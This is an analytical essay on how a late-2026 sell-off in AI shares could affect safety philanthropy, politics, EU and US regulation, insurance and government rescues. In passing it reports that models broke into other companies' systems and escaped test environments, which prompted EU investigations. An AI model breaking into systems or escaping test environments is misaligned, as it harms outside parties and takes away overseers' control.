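Anthropic's founders and staff may become the next large source of money. The seven founders have pledged 80 per cent of their shares to charity. They hold about 1.69 billion shares between them (Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*), so the pledge covers about 1.35 billion. The pledge's value has changed a great deal in a few weeks.

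| Date | Share price | Value of the pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Last private funding round | About $59 | $79bn |
| Offer price, November 2026 | $83.00 | $112bn |
| First trade, 19 November | $111.50 | $151bn |
| Low on 24 November | $75.61 | $102bn |
| Close on 4 December | $91.88 | $124bn |

The November low comes from *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark* (Faridi, 2026), and the December price from *Anthropic’s ANT Falls More Than 2% in Dec. 7 Overnight Trading* (EconoTimes, 2026). In the five days from the first trade to the low, the pledge's value fell by about $49 billion, more than 25 times what the eleven funders expected to give to AI safety in all of 2026.

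Even at the lowest price, the pledge is far larger than existing funding. One per cent of it at the 4 December price would be about $1.2 billion. The founders' intentions therefore matter more than the share price. Anthropic told investors that the pledges are voluntary and revocable, and the founders have not settled when they will give or to whom. AFP's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026) reports that many of the company's founders and staff have close ties to effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most cost-effective ways to do good. The movement favours AI safety, but also global health, which could absorb all of this money.

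Many Anthropic staff cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). A deep fall in the share price before then would reduce what they could give, and charities told Pollard that they were not counting on an immediate windfall.

Some safety groups are already expanding, though. Coefficient wants them to be ready for new donors, because hiring takes time. It recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may not be trustworthy, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress and is roughly tripling its capacity. Grants of that length would carry both groups through a short slump. But if the new donors didn't appear, the groups would have to renew their grants in 2028 or 2029 with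 much larger payrolls than ever before.

Money from Anthropic's founders would also create a conflict of interest. Researchers who depend on it might hesitate to publish findings that hurt Anthropic's share price, because those findings would also reduce their funding.

### The collapse of FTX

AI safety groups have lost a major donor before. In February 2022 the Future Fund, the charitable arm of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange FTX, said it would give at least $100 million that year and perhaps as much as $1 billion, with AI safety among its main causes. By September it had promised about $160 million. FTX failed in November, when it could not return its customers' deposits. The fund's staff resigned the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy and warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its grants.

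Some grantees lost money they had planned to spend. Others had to return money they had already received, because FTX's lawyers were recovering funds to repay its customers. The Alignment Research Center, which later spun off the evaluator METR, said it would return $1.25 million. Effective Ventures, a charity that housed several effective altruist organisations, agreed to pay back about $26.8 million.

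Open Philanthropy invited groups that had lost FTX grants to apply to it. But it paused most new commitments on long-term risks for several weeks and expected to be more selective afterwards, because the same amount of money had to cover more applicants. Its own donors had also become poorer, as Meta's shares fell by 64 per cent in 2022. That summer, Open Philanthropy cut its planned grants to charities recommended by GiveWell, which rates charities by cost-effectiveness, from $500 million to $350 million, partly because of the stock market fall. The cut affected global health rather than AI, but it shows that lower share prices can reduce grants within months.

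FTX's collapse was harsher than an ordinary correction would be, because fraud wiped out the donor overnight and put past grants at risk. After a correction, donors still own their shares and nobody can reclaim what they have already given. But an AI correction could be worse in one respect, because it would hurt the donors who might otherwise replace one another. Most large funders in 2026 have stakes in AI developers or big technology companies, whereas the main alternative funder in 2022 had made its money in social media, not cryptocurrency.

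Government institutes are less exposed to share prices, but they are small. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models before and after release, said in 2025 that it had £66 million a year. That is less than a tenth of what Coefficient expected to give to AI safety in 2026. Its American counterpart began with about $10 million in 2024. Some public funding is also combined with company money. When the British institute launched a £15 million fund for alignment research in July 2025, the fund's partners included Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business.

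Tax revenue falls in a slump, so governments might also cut funding for their AI safety institutes, but no such cut has been publicly reported since the sell-off of autumn 2026. Politics has affected the institutes more than finance has. In June 2025, during the boom, the US government removed "safety" from its institute's name and told it to concentrate on standards, national security and helping American companies.

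### Would a crash discredit warnings about AI?

People who warn about advanced AI have often built their reputations by predicting fast progress. Many politicians would see a crash as proof that these people were wrong, even if the models were still improving. *Bubble Politics* predicts four consequences. Experts who urged politicians to take AI seriously would lose credibility, as would policies that favour the industry, such as easier permits for data centres. Safety laws aimed at catastrophes would become harder to pass, because the case for them rests on the most ambitious forecasts. Populist campaigns against AI would become more attractive, since their leaders could ignore expert advice that seemed to have failed.

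Leicht advised experts whose forecasts had depended on the boom to keep quiet for a while, because publicly explaining what they had really meant would only remind people of the contrast. *The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble* shares his worry and predicts that funders, journals and journalists will lose interest and young researchers will stay away. But it recommends that researchers become more active by pointing to harm that AI already causes, working with people who study AI ethics, and criticising companies that exaggerated.

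That essay assumes that a bubble would mean large language models were not a path to artificial general intelligence. The assumption looks weak after 2026, when shares fell but the models' progress did not slow. The accidents that summer, in which models broke into other companies' systems, also gave people who warn about AI stronger evidence than forecasts.

People distrusted the companies' motives before the sell-off. Critics had long accused Anthropic of "doom marketing", or making its products sound impressive by calling them dangerous, according to Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026). A crash would make that charge more damaging, because investors who lost money could say the warnings had misled them. Independent researchers would probably suffer too, since few voters distinguish them from the companies.

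Most US adults already thought AI was developing too fast before prices fell. In an AP-NORC poll published on 8 October 2026, 64 per cent said so, while 8 per cent said it was developing too slowly. The poll came out two days after the Nasdaq's record, so it can't show how a correction affects public opinion. It does show that people were worried about AI at the height of the boom, and that their concern did not depend on AI companies losing money.

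Leicht's prediction about populism fits events best so far. According to *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* (Tangermann, 2026), investors at Anthropic's share sale faced the prospect of a Congress led by lawmakers who had campaigned against data centres. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had proposed a ban on superintelligent AI in September, during the boom, and Newsweek reported that Sanders called AI a "national emergency" in early December. The sell-off did not start this movement and hasn't visibly weakened it. No one has yet observed the loss of credibility that Leicht feared, but the Nasdaq's fall of roughly an eighth is much milder than the crash he described.

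### Or would it help to pass restrictions?

Some campaigners see a crash as their best chance to restrict AI. AI companies would have less money for lobbying and less influence over politicians, and their executives would be busy saving their businesses. Artists, trade unions, environmentalists and safety advocates could then unite behind limits on computing power, rules on training data and product liability. These campaigners accept that warnings about superintelligence would sound less convincing, but they think enough people would still support restrictions because they dislike AI companies for other reasons. One campaigner who made this case in 2024 later decided a crash was less likely because the incoming US administration had close ties to technology investors, and he has since revised his estimate again.

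The companies could lose a lot of political money. Leading the Future, a campaign fund backed by AI investors and executives, said it raised $125 million in 2025. But supporters of regulation also depend on AI wealth. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that backs candidates who favour AI safeguards.

Earlier crashes give the campaigners mixed support. In July 2002, nine days after WorldCom filed for bankruptcy, President George W. Bush signed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which made executives personally certify their companies' accounts. Congress had acted quickly against a weakened industry. However, the law protected investors, who had lost money in the crash, and a similar law after an AI crash might cover data-centre debt and the pension funds that bought it without requiring extra testing of models.

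After FTX failed, Congress passed no major restrictions on cryptocurrency while the industry was weak. Crypto companies and investors then spent more than $100 million on the 2024 elections, and in 2025 Congress passed a digital currency law that the industry wanted. A crash may therefore give campaigners only a year or two to act, and they would need a bill ready beforehand. The prediction is untested in AI, since the new Congress does not meet until January 2027.

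### Duties that stay the same in a slump

A law can protect safety work from a slump if it imposes the same duty whatever a company earns. Since August 2025 the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks, secure them against theft and report serious incidents. The law identifies these models mainly by the compute used to train them, so a developer whose revenue halves still has the same duties.

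Penalties are less stable because the maximum fine falls when revenue does. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to restrict a model's sale and fine its developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. With OpenAI's forecast revenue of $35 billion for 2026, the maximum would be about $1.05 billion, or what OpenAI lost in a week during its worst quarter. Even a smaller fine would hurt a company that makes no profit.

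A fine deters less when the chance of being caught is lower. Suppose a developer could save $200 million by neglecting its duties. A $1.05 billion fine would outweigh the saving only if the chance of paying it was above about 19 per cent. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, sets penalties of up to $1 million per violation, an amount OpenAI was losing about every ten minutes. The threat of losing the European market, or the publicity from a violation, probably matters more to a developer than these fines.

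Enforcement had become more active by December 2026. Reuters, citing another news agency, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that month, after their models escaped from test environments. The Next Web reported that some lawyers argue the Act's research exemption covers such tests, and a developer short of money would have good reason to make the same argument.

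Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?* that Anthropic asked for compulsory checks on AI during the sell-off and delayed training its next model. Such checks would suit a company that wants its rivals to bear the same costs, and Anthropic had plenty of cash. A developer short of cash might be less willing to support them.

Lawsuits are a weaker safeguard than rules because they usually come after the harm and depend on the company being able to pay. If a developer entered Chapter 11 bankruptcy, the court would normally halt private lawsuits against it, and victims would wait for payment with other unsecured creditors. US bankruptcy law generally lets a state continue a case that enforces public safety rules, though the state cannot collect money damages ahead of other creditors. Any order in California's case against OpenAI requiring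 the company to change how it tests models could therefore survive a bankruptcy, but a large damages award might never be paid in full.

### Whether insurers would demand care

Insurance could make a developer pay for carelessness before any accident happens. Suppose an insurer covers accidents up to $20 billion. If the chance of an accident that large is 0.5 per cent a year, claims will average $100 million a year. If the developer starts to rush and the chance rises to 2.25 per cent, claims will average $450 million. An insurer that noticed the change would raise its annual price by at least $350 million, and even a manager who planned to leave before any accident would have to find that money this year.

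Trout notes that insurers also refuse cover, require safety standards, inspect customers and pay for research. But insurance also gives companies less reason to avoid accidents, and insurers sometimes try to win business by charging too little or accept paperwork instead of real checks. He expects insurance to work best for catastrophes that hurt outsiders, where ordinary market pressure is weakest.

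The compulsory catastrophe cover he proposes would ideally come from a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. Members would want each other to be careful because they would share the cost of accidents. He would not let a developer meet the requirement with a "pure captive", an insurer it owns alone, because the developer would only be insuring itself with its own money. Compulsory cover would be hard for a developer to drop when cash ran short. But the members of a mutual would all be AI companies, and a correction could leave them all short of money just when the mutual needed more capital from them.

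So far insurers have mostly been moving away from AI, and they have no reason to inspect risks they refuse to cover. In July 2026 they appeared to be preparing to exclude AI risk from their policies (Jergler, 2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*). By November exclusions were spreading through general liability policies and those that cover professional mistakes (Lucas, 2026, *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*). Even without specific AI exclusions, Trout expects standard policies to exclude warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure, which include many of the disasters that people fear from AI.

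Developers therefore carry much of the risk themselves. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic's insurance did not fully pay for its $1.5 billion copyright settlement, and that the company has promised to cover some customers' legal losses without limit. Those customers would lose this protection if a severe slump left the company unable to pay.

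Governments could help create a better market for AI insurance. In *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, Allen (2026) proposes four policies to build one in the United States, with the aim of speeding up the use of AI. Insurance designed for that purpose might mainly cover the ordinary mistakes that worry business customers and leave out catastrophes. It is still only a prediction that insurance would protect safety spending from cuts in a slump.

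### Help for a weakened industry

Governments may shield AI companies from a crash instead of protecting the public from them. They could lend to the companies, buy shares in them, or relax rules that cost them money. Because so much of the stock market and the construction industry depends on AI, a government could present this as saving jobs and pensions, and as keeping ahead of China.

Expecting a rescue can make a company less careful, an effect Trout calls "charity hazard". In the small model of one developer, owners who expected the government to absorb half their loss would accept twice the risk (1 per cent instead of 0.5 per cent in the base case).

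In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief suggested that the US government might guarantee loans for AI chips, then withdrew the remark after criticism. A White House adviser said there would be no federal bailout for AI. The government had rescued the struggling chip maker Intel three months earlier by buying about 10 per cent of it, but so far it has not rescued a frontier developer.

A government rescue can bring stricter rules as well as help. Eleven days after the attacks of September 2001, Congress gave US airlines $5 billion in cash and up to $10 billion in loan guarantees, and limited their liability for the attacks to the amount of their insurance. Two months later it created a federal agency to take over airport security from the airlines' contractors, and taxpayers paid for much of the extra security. A government that rescued an AI developer could likewise demand embedded inspectors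 or a minimum share of compute for safety research, and a company without other funding could hardly refuse.

Governments have also moved to relax AI rules when companies were doing well. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's duties for high-risk uses by up to 16 months, to reduce the burden on business. A month later President Trump ordered federal officials to challenge state AI laws in court. Both cited competitiveness, an argument that would sound more urgent if the companies were in trouble. In the first two months of the sell-off, though, regulators and prosecutors mainly acted against OpenAI and Anthropic, and were not visibly going easier on them to protect them from a slump.
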